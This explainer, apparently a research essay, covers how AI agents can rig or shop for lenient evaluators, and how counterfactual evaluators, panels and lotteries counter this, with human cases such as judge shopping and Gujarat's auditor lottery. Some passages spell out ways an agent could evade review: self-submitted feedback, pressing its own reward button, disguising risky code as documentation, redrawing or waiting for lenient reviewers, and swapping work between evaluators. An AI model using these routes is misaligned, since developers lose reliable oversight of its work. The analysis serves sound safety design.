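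Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to their grid world of rocks and diamonds, now with two possible evaluators. The user may like or dislike each kind of object. An expert reports these tastes correctly, while a fool approves of anything. A simple reward model treats the feedback from either one as accurate, so the agent usually scores more by visiting the fool and collecting everything. To prevent this, they specify a safe default policy that stays in the left half of the map, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. The agent may go anywhere, but the reward model uses only the feedback that the default policy would have received.

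The default policy therefore determines the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues suggest training this policy in a sealed-off simulation to a modest, perhaps subhuman, level of skill. The reward model can use the resulting feedback as given, because a safe policy would have produced it. The agent still needs a world model good enough to predict feedback it may never receive.

### Testing the definition in a grid world

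Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one in a grid of twelve squares. The agent's father is one square west of its starting square, and its mother is two squares east. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 points to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 points.

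The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first. If it visits neither, its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the right career for it is the one she would name. Both agents learned by trial and error, with training repeated 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents.

They scored both agents by the mother's verdict. The table gives the score of the best policy each agent could learn. The column for required asking isn't from their experiments but follows from the same rules if the agent has to visit its mother before doing anything else.

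| What the agent believes about its parents | Standard agent | Required to ask the mother | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | –0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but either career is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that its parents disagree, both tested agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent knows what its mother would say, so it goes straight to the money in one move. The standard agent also knows, but its rule counts only answers it has received, so it walks to the mother first and then to the money. This takes five moves and loses 0.4 more points than the counterfactual agent's route, whichever career is right.

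When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn it 0.7 points. If it stays undecided and takes the money, it earns 4.9 by its own mixed measure, but –0.1 by the measure its parents agree on. The counterfactual agent is scored by what its parents would say even if it never asks them, so it fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

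When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 points, which is its true average in the half of cases where the parents agree. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and scores –0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

This last gap depends on whom the researchers named. If they had scored the agents by the father's verdict, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2 points. The experiment shows how many points an agent loses by asking someone other than the named evaluator, not that the mother was the better choice. The score of –0.1 is stronger evidence against the standard agent, because in that case both parents agree that it did the wrong thing.

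The bottom row shows that the counterfactual agent doesn't have to consult the person it is named for. If the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so the agent saves two moves by asking him instead.

#### When the counterfactual agent doesn't ask

The counterfactual agent may ask nobody. Suppose only the mother's answer is informative, and the agent gives probability $q$ to her saying "doctor". If it visits her before choosing, it gains $q - 0.4$ points over going straight for the money, and $10(1-q) - 0.4$ points over going straight for the stethoscope. It therefore visits her only if $q$ is between 40% and 96%. At 50%, visiting her gains 0.1 points over going straight for the money, which is the better of the two direct options.

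This is efficient if the agent's beliefs are right. If the agent is wrongly certain that she would say "banker", it takes the money and never learns that she would have said "doctor". Developers who distrust an agent's beliefs may reasonably require it to ask, accepting some pointless questions in order to catch such errors.

#### When the imagined person and the real one disagree

A counterfactual evaluator's preferences can also come to differ from those of the person it stands for. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar definition, which scores an AI by the preferences its user would have had if the AI had done nothing. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but without encouragement he never tries. An assistant scored by this undisturbed Derek's preferences should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates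 it and rates each further step at –10, but the assistant is still scored by the preferences he would have had without its influence.

The assistant might have manipulated Derek into his latest opinion, so his case doesn't prove that the real person's latest opinion should always take precedence. But the definition also ignores opinions reached with legitimate help. A good tutor or therapist changes what people think, and Carroll and colleagues point out that judging by undisturbed preferences means giving up on improving them.

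### Letting a panel define the goal

Under a panel definition, the agent may ask whomever it likes, because no single person's answer determines what is right. Suppose the four pairs of answers the child's parents could give are equally likely. If both parents would name the same career, that career is right, and if they would disagree, each career gets half the weight.

A child who hears "banker" from its mother knows that the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. Banking has a weight of 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so

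$$P(R_B \mid MB) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$$

Hearing "doctor" from her would lower the weight to 1/4. The father's answers have the same effect, so the child expects an average weight of 1/2 whichever parent it asks. The original rule would have moved the weight to 1 or 0.

The panel also removes the advantage of knowing the parents well. Suppose the child reads a diary which shows that the mother would say "banker". The weight of banking rises to 3/4 at once, because her answer is half of the verdict whether or not the child asks her, so asking her adds nothing. Asking the father will move the weight to 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the average stays at 3/4. Under the original rule, the child could use the same diary to choose which parent to ask.

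#### Equal weights and unequal influence

An even split doesn't give the parents equal influence over what the child does. In the grid world, the money is worth 10 times the weight of banking, and the stethoscope is worth the weight of medicine. The agent therefore prefers the stethoscope only if the weight of banking is below 1/11. If one parent answers "doctor", that weight falls only to 1/4, and visiting both parents loses more points in moves than it gains. An agent with this panel definition would take the money without asking anyone, and expect 4.9 points.

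The agent hasn't rigged anything, since it couldn't have changed the panel's verdict. But whenever the parents disagree, the career with the larger rewards wins. Developers who want panel members to have equal influence also have to put the members' reward functions on a common scale, which is a separate decision from who sits on the panel.

They could instead give every member a veto. Carroll and colleagues consider such a rule for a person whose preferences may change. The AI may act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. In the example of Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist, the only policy the rule allows is doing nothing.

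#### Panels in practice

Researchers have built systems on this principle and call the approach virtual democracy. Such a system learns a model of each stakeholder's preferences, predicts how each would judge the options in a new case, and combines the predictions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists applications to autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange.

How people's answers are combined affects whether the agent can gain by choosing whom to ask. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes one approach that pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single model to them, and another that predicts each person's preferences separately and then holds a vote. If a learner asks Anna 90 questions and Ben 10, a pooled model will mostly reflect Anna's preferences. With separate models, the learner predicts Anna's preferences more accurately than Ben's, but each of them still has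 one vote.

*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter in content labelling. The study tested a system that asks one annotator about each item and tries to predict how the whole pool's answers would be spread. One of its datasets contained 990 chatbot conversations, which 172 people had judged for safety. The researchers measured the gap between the predicted and actual spread, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

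| How the system chose the annotator | Gap for the whole pool | Gap for the worst-predicted tenth of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| The annotator least like the others | 0.142 | 0.370 |
| No choice: trained on every available answer | 0.105 | 0.479 |

Choosing unusual annotators gave a less accurate picture of the pool but a better one of the people whom the model understood least. The model learned from the answers without tracking who had given them, so people had more influence if the system asked them more often. Van der Meer and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted minority views to count as much as majority ones. One of their other methods picks the annotator who has most often given the rarest label so far. A developer might well choose such a weighting openly, but an agent free to pick annotators could use the same effect to favour answers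 that served its goals. The researchers also found that their approach depends on a large and varied pool.

Jury learning models each annotator individually. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, had 18 moderators of online communities compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

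Defining a panel therefore protects the goal only if the agent cannot control who is on it. Gordon and colleagues also provide a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. A developer can use it to see how much a verdict depends on who was chosen, but an agent allowed to edit the jury could use it to find out whom to replace.

### Naming the wrong person

None of these arrangements guarantees that the evaluator is right. If the default policy in the world of rocks and diamonds had led to the fool, the agent would follow the fool's answers and collect everything, and the proof that it has no incentive to tamper would still hold. The fool's mistakes would also be harder to notice, because the agent would take none of the detours or evasive steps that reveal a rigged process.

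Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model is based on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. Fixing the evaluator prevents the chatbot from choosing a version of Charlie who is easier to satisfy, but it also preserves any mistakes in his initial preferences.

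A panel can reduce a bad evaluator's influence without removing the error. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that considers the expert and the fool equally credible may ask both and average their answers. If the user dislikes rocks, the expert's –1 and the fool's +1 cancel out, and the agent concludes that rocks don't matter.

The developers also have to define the evaluator so that the agent can't satisfy the definition some other way. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process based on "asking a parent" needs definitions of both "asking" and "parent". They think that fully defining such processes could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie a system's symbols to the things they stand for.

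The invented cases in Everitt and colleagues' paper show what can go wrong without such definitions. A city puts an AI in charge of its water, traffic and public funding, and the AI learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can submit the form itself, repeatedly, and soon approves all of its own actions. In another case, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot learns to press it by banging its head against a wall. The city had named its residents as the evaluators and the user had named himself, but the software counted any form submission or button press as feedback, regardless of its source.

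A counterfactual definition helps here if the default policy is well behaved. If the default policy never touches the web form, the imagined history contains only the residents' submissions, so forged ones don't count. But the developers then have to specify the default policy and when the imagined history begins, and the agent has to predict that history accurately.

### Fixed rules that work as menus

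A rule set in advance can still let the agent choose its evaluator. Suppose a family decides that the mother answers questions in the morning and the father answers them in the afternoon. A child who knows what each parent will say can choose between them by choosing when to ask. The same problem arises with any rule that selects the evaluator by something the agent controls.

Plaintiffs could choose their judge in courts with single-judge divisions. Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) describes a 2022 order that sent every case filed in Amarillo to one judge, so plaintiffs selected him by filing there.

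Patent applicants have less direct control, but some still appear to use it. The US patent office selects an examiner partly by looking at the earlier patents that an application cites. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, studied 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. In their first filing, before the office had chosen an examiner, firms were more likely to cite patents that lenient examiners had handled. They waited until after the choice to cite patents that tough examiners had handled. Each citation could be genuine, since the firm needed to control only its timing.

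Attorneys can also word a patent application so that the office sends it to a unit that approves more patents. Crouch (2026) describes this "targeted drafting" in *An Old Trick in the Patent Book*. Companies sell software that predicts the unit and suggests changes to the wording. Crouch traces the idea back to Alexander Graham Bell, who titled his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later accused Bell of being vague on purpose and said the examiner had not realised the application covered the transmission of speech, but the patent survived.

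Automated matching has the same weakness. Large AI conferences assign reviewers partly by comparing each submission with the reviewers' earlier papers. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that a colluding author and reviewer could adjust what each of them submitted to move the reviewer from 101st place among the best matches for a paper to the top five about 92% of the time. Some conferences had stopped letting reviewers bid for papers because bids were easy to manipulate, and had assumed that text matching was safer. After the researchers reported the problem, the platform that manages the conferences added safeguards.

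A coding agent could do much the same if its developers sent security changes to a strict reviewer and documentation changes to a lenient one. The agent could describe a risky change as documentation, or split it so that each part looked harmless. Jury learning could be exploited in a similar way, because Gordon and colleagues let the subject of a comment influence who is on the jury. That is sensible when strangers write the comments, but less so when the system being judged writes them.

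Developers still need to match evaluators to the subject, because a pharmacist should check doses and a security engineer should check security code. They can base the match on something the agent doesn't write, such as the user's original request or the files that a change affects. They can also apply the counterfactual definition to the rule and use the evaluator it would have selected if the agent had followed the default policy.

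When the agent must have some control over who answers its queries, a later check can make shopping for a lenient evaluator less attractive. For example, lenient patent examiners usually grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to invalidate, and Barber and Diestre found that firms shopped for examiners mainly in fields where lawsuits were rare.

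## What does drawing the evaluator by lot guarantee?

Drawing the evaluator by lot stops an agent from steering its goal by choosing whom to ask, even if the agent knows exactly what everybody would answer. This holds only if someone other than the agent runs the draw and the agent puts its question to whoever is drawn. If the agent can draw again, refuse to ask or wait for a favourable name, it regains some of the control the lottery took away.

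### The child and the coin

Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor". When the child could choose, it asked its mother and scored 10 points. Now a neighbour tosses a fair coin, and the child must ask its mother on heads and its father on tails.

Nothing the child does can change the coin or the parents' answers, so it hears "banker" with probability 1/2. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, every policy $\pi$ gives

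$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n) = \tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$$

The child therefore expects $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 5.5$ points whatever it does. Once the coin has landed, the child knows which career it will get and can't change that either, so the process is unriggable.

It is also uninfluenceable if we count the coin as part of the environment. The single environment $\mu_{BD}$ then splits into two equally likely ones, $\mu_{BD}^{H}$ for heads and $\mu_{BD}^{T}$ for tails, and the rule $\eta$ that ties careers to environments is

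$$P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}^{H}) = 1, \qquad P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}^{T}) = 1$$

A child who hears "banker" from its mother knows that the coin landed heads, so this rule makes it certain that banking is the right career, as the original learning rule does. The same holds for tails and medicine. The right career is now whatever the parent picked by the coin would say, which is a fact about the world that asking reveals but doesn't change.

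The parents who privately tossed coins gave a weaker guarantee, because a child who found its mother's diary could use it to choose whom to ask. When the neighbour's coin picks between those parents, the diary is harmless. The chance of hearing "banker" rises to 3/4 if the diary shows that the mother would say "banker" and falls to 1/4 if it shows "doctor", but the average stays at 1/2. A lottery therefore still works even if the agent has spent months learning its evaluators' habits.

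The lottery gives the same expected reward function as a panel that weights the parents equally, but the child behaves differently. When the parents disagree, the child always chooses banking under the panel definition but becomes a doctor half the time under the lottery. The lottery gives both parents equal influence without requiring their reward functions to be on a common scale. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Its drawback, as the name suggests, is that the child follows one parent's view and ignores the other's entirely.

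The lottery removes the opportunity to shop but leaves the incentive. If the child could bias the coin so that its mother came up with probability $q$, it would expect $1 + 9q$ points. Each extra percentage point would add 0.09 points, and complete control would add 4.5 over a fair coin. If an agent can read or guess the seed of the random number generator, the developer hasn't put the draw outside the agent's control.

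### Loosening the rules

Small concessions can undo much of the guarantee. The table shows what these concessions are worth to the child when its parents are certain to disagree. If the child doesn't ask, its goal stays halfway between the two careers.

| What the child may do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ask whichever parent the coin picks | 5.5 |
| Load the coin so that the mother comes up 60% of the time | 6.4 |
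| Toss again once if the father comes up | 7.75 |
| See who came up, and refuse to ask the father | 7.75 |
| Toss up to ten times, stopping when the mother comes up | 9.99 |
| Choose a parent | 10 |

#### Drawing again

If a share $p$ of a large pool is lenient and the agent may draw up to $k$ times, the chance that it meets at least one lenient evaluator is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, a single draw has a 10% chance of finding a lenient evaluator. The chance rises to 65% with ten draws and 90% with 22. Deducting points for each redraw won't stop an agent that gains $G$ points from a lenient evaluator if the deduction is less than $pG$. The child gains 9 points when the coin favours its mother, which happens half the time, so it would accept a deduction of up to 4.5 points per toss.

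Developers can accidentally let an agent redraw its evaluator. A coding agent might close a review request and open an identical one, or let a request time out so that the software sends it to somebody else. Developers can prevent this by recording the first draw and sending any later version of the same work to the same evaluator.

Redraws are worse if the agent sees the verdict before deciding whether to draw again, because it can then exploit ordinary mistakes. Suppose nobody in the pool is lenient and each evaluator independently approves 10% of unacceptable actions by mistake. An agent that keeps submitting an unacceptable action to new evaluators has a 65% chance of getting it approved within ten attempts. If a tenth of the pool is instead lenient and approves 60% of such actions, the chance rises to 80%.

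#### Striking names from a list

Some lotteries draw several names and let the people involved strike some of them. US brokerage firms and their customers choose arbitrators for many of their disputes this way. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, estimate that selecting arbitrators without either side's input would increase consumers' awards by \$60,000 on average.

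This is because firms know more about the arbitrators than consumers do. Egan and colleagues base this on two decades of cases where they could see the random list, the arbitrator selected and the outcome. In their model, firms strike names according to the arbitrators' reputations, while uninformed consumers strike at random.

Suppose a lottery draws three names from a pool in which 10% of the evaluators are lenient. The agent strikes one name, and another party strikes one. If the other party strikes at random, the remaining evaluator is lenient 15% of the time. If the other party knows the evaluators as well as the agent does, that falls to 2.8%. If the agent strikes both names, it rises to 27%, the same as for three draws. Klerman and Reilly's proposal to let each side veto an arbitration company or two therefore depends on both sides knowing which companies to veto.

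#### Reversing the outcome

An agent may also be able to change what each result of the draw leads to. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a game of chess in which a coin toss decides the agent's side and its goal. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins. On tails it plays black and earns a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that on heads it would play white while wanting white not to win.

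The agent has an even chance of each goal whether or not it reverses the goals, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses the goals and then plays to lose. The averages are unchanged, but the agent learns the opposite of what its designers intended from the coin. Counting the coin as part of the environment doesn't make this process uninfluenceable, because heads leads to one goal if the agent leaves the rule alone and to the other if the agent reverses it.

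With evaluators, the equivalent is swapping which piece of work each one judges. Suppose an agent has produced one sound piece and one flawed piece, and a coin toss decides which goes to a strict evaluator and which to a lenient one. As in the earlier example, the strict evaluator approves 10% of flawed work and the lenient one 60%, so the flawed piece has a 35% chance of approval. If the agent can swap the pieces after the toss, it always sends the flawed one to the lenient evaluator, which raises that chance to 60%. Each evaluator still judges one piece, so the lottery would look fair to a developer who checked only how often each evaluator was chosen.

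#### Refusing to ask, and seeing who was drawn

Refusing is most useful to an agent that can see the result of the draw. The child who asks its mother but refuses to ask its father expects 7.75 points (see the table). An agent that can't see the draw may still refuse if it dislikes what the whole pool would answer. If both parents would say "doctor", the child does better by staying undecided, even if the parent is chosen by lot. Developers can prevent such refusals by having their own software send the question, or by treating a missing answer as a refusal of permission.

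An agent that must ask whichever reviewer is drawn, but sees the reviewer's name first, can still choose what to submit and when. If a new reviewer is drawn each morning, the agent can save its risky changes for a lenient one. Waiting then has the same effect as redrawing, and if a tenth of the reviewers are lenient, the agent has a 65% chance of getting one within ten days. The agent can also adapt its work to the reviewer, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues adapted its advice to each user. It is therefore safer if the agent finishes its work before the draw and doesn't learn who judged it until the verdict is final.

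### What the lottery doesn't supply

If a lottery picks evaluator $i$ with probability $q_i$, and that evaluator would name the reward function $R_i$, the agent's expected reward function is the pool's weighted average, $\sum_i q_i R_i$. The agent can't change the probabilities or the answers, but the lottery doesn't guarantee that the answers are good. If nobody in the pool can see a certain fault, any evaluator drawn will miss it.

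The pool can also become more biased while the lottery stays fair. According to a summary of the arbitration study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2019), arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so they compete by becoming friendlier to the industry. Egan and colleagues attribute 40% of the \$60,000 effect to the resulting bias across the whole pool, which even a well-informed consumer can't avoid. They also say that paying arbitrators more or giving the parties more choice would help informed consumers but hurt uninformed ones. A lottery with no strikes would remove the arbitrators' reason to please anyone in particular, but it wouldn't by itself replace those already biased.

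Similar cases may also get different answers. If 10% of evaluators would approve a piece of work and the rest would reject it, two identical pieces sent to separately drawn evaluators get different verdicts 18% of the time. This matters a great deal to a person whose application depends on the draw, but it has less effect on a reward model trained on thousands of answers, because the model will mostly learn the average.

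How often developers draw an evaluator therefore matters. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions during training and 10% of the evaluators in a large pool are lenient. If developers draw a new evaluator for every question, lenient evaluators will nearly always answer between 8% and 12% of the questions. If they draw one evaluator for the whole run, there is a 10% chance that a lenient evaluator answers everything. The expected share is the same in both cases, but only frequent draws make an extreme result unlikely, and they aren't possible for a single irreversible decision.

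A lottery also does not ensure that the most knowledgeable person answers. In the experiment with the three professors, random assignment sent most of the system's questions to people whose answers were nearly worthless. Developers can limit the draw to qualified evaluators, but each restriction makes the result more predictable, and a pool of one is the same as fixed assignment. The pool may not need to be very large. Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that moderate randomness can discourage judge shopping, because a lottery among twelve judges eliminated most of Waco's new patent suits.

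### Drawing a panel

Drawing three evaluators and following the majority reduces the risk of a lenient verdict when lenient evaluators are rare. If each draw has an independent chance $p$ of producing one, the chance that at least two of the three are lenient is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single evaluator.

| Share of the pool that is lenient | One evaluator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
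|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

In the bottom row, panels make the result worse, because a larger panel reflects the majority of the pool more reliably. Panels help when a few evaluators are bad, but not when most of them are. For the same reason, they suppress minority views. A view held by 10% of the pool has a 10% chance of deciding the case when a single evaluator is drawn at random, but only a 2.8% chance with a panel of three. Developers may want this when the minority is careless, but not when it has different values.

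Panels also don't make redraws safe. If 10% of the pool is lenient, an agent that can draw up to ten panels of three will find one with a lenient majority about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single evaluator with no redraws. It makes sense to limit redraws before enlarging the panel, because limiting redraws costs almost nothing, while a panel of three triples the number of answers the developers have to pay for.

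If the developers required all three evaluators to approve, they would catch more of the flawed work but also reject more of the sound work. If three strict evaluators each independently approve 90% of sound work, all three will approve only 73% of it, and the developers would reject the other 27%.

### Measuring leniency

Assigning evaluators by lot lets developers compare them fairly, as researchers did with the judges in Waco, but only if each evaluator judges enough cases. Evaluators who approve 50% and 77.5% of what they see are easy to tell apart after judging 50 pieces each. If the rates were 50% and 55%, each would have to judge about 800 pieces before the gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A developer who compares dozens of evaluators should also expect a few to look lenient by chance.

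Researchers can also use random assignment to learn what effects a verdict has. Ganglmair and colleagues cite research on criminal courts that uses differences between judges to measure how the length of a prison sentence affects later employment. If courts randomly assign similar defendants to harsh and lenient judges, later differences in the defendants' employment probably result from the judges' decisions.

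Developers could use the same method to find out whether a lenient reviewer is too easy or the strict one is too hard. Suppose each reviews 200 pieces of code, half of them sound, and the developers later learn which pieces failed. With the approval rates used above, they would find:

| | Sound pieces approved | Flawed pieces approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 90 | 10 |
| Lenient reviewer | 95 | 60 |

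The lenient reviewer approves 55 more pieces, and 50 of those are flawed. If most of the extra pieces had been sound, the developers would have had reason to worry about the strict reviewer instead. Developers can make this comparison only for work whose results someone can check later. For a question of taste, approval rates show that two evaluators differ but not which is right.

An agent that can read such records and see which evaluator was drawn can also use them to decide when to submit its weakest work, so developers should keep the records away from it.

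### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories that pollute heavily in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and for years they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to test an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

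Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Regulators, auditors and plants still agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported. Duflo and colleagues describe this price competition as consistent with "auditor shopping", in which a plant looks for an auditor who will give it a favourable report.

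The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants in a new system with four parts:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
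- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure the old system's errors, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that still chose their auditors. The results were especially clear for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

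| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors the plants had chosen falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them, and the dust readings still cluster suspiciously below the limit.

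Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the project, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

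Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. The pool already contained auditors who could measure pollution accurately, and they did so more often when the plant couldn't replace them and someone might check their work.

Plants also kept submitting audits, whereas many patent owners in Waco stopped filing suits. In the first year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, 70% and 64% did. Neither difference was statistically significant. Plants had a strong reason to submit one, because those that didn't risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. But 30% of plants in the new system still submitted none each year, which shows that the requirement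 was looser in practice than on paper.

#### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much of the 80% was due to the lottery. The lottery might have achieved little alone, because a randomly assigned auditor could still have accepted a bribe, or pocketed a low fee without taking any samples. The repeat visits might also have achieved little alone, since auditors who hoped for more work would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. The researchers expected the parts to reinforce one another. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped independently, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment.

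A reform in Italy gives better evidence about the lottery itself. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. The government then introduced random assignment as part of a larger austerity package. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the other measures took effect immediately, while each town switched to the lottery only when its current auditor's term ended. During the transition, only some towns had the lottery, although the rest of the package applied to all of them.

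*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses these differences in timing to estimate the lottery's effect. The lottery broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effect was largest where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture by the mayor. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a lottery works better when it draws from people who know the job. These outcomes show that towns came closer to the national government's financial goals, but they are less direct evidence of honest auditing than Gujarat's repeat measurements.

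#### What the state kept

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved a lottery for assigning auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic auditors, but it needed the High Court's consent and didn't start the scheme until 2015. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced the random assignment and repeat checks. The regulator's software now makes the draw, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who visits a plant.

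3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by an organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that officials in Gujarat were still reading through the audits themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official explained that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Gujarat therefore kept the lottery and the fixed fee without the check that gave auditors a reason to be accurate. The 80% reduction came from the full package, so we can't assume that the statewide scheme achieved the same.

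Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model, but 3ie reports that neither state had changed its rules by 2019. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. In June 2026, the environment minister described the process and rules as complete, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

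The national rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company behind a project among an auditor's duties. This may only mean that the company commissions whichever auditor the lottery picked, but if companies can pick their own auditor for some audits, they can still shop for a lenient one. As a further check, government inspections continue alongside the audits, and an official's report overrides an auditor's if the two conflict.
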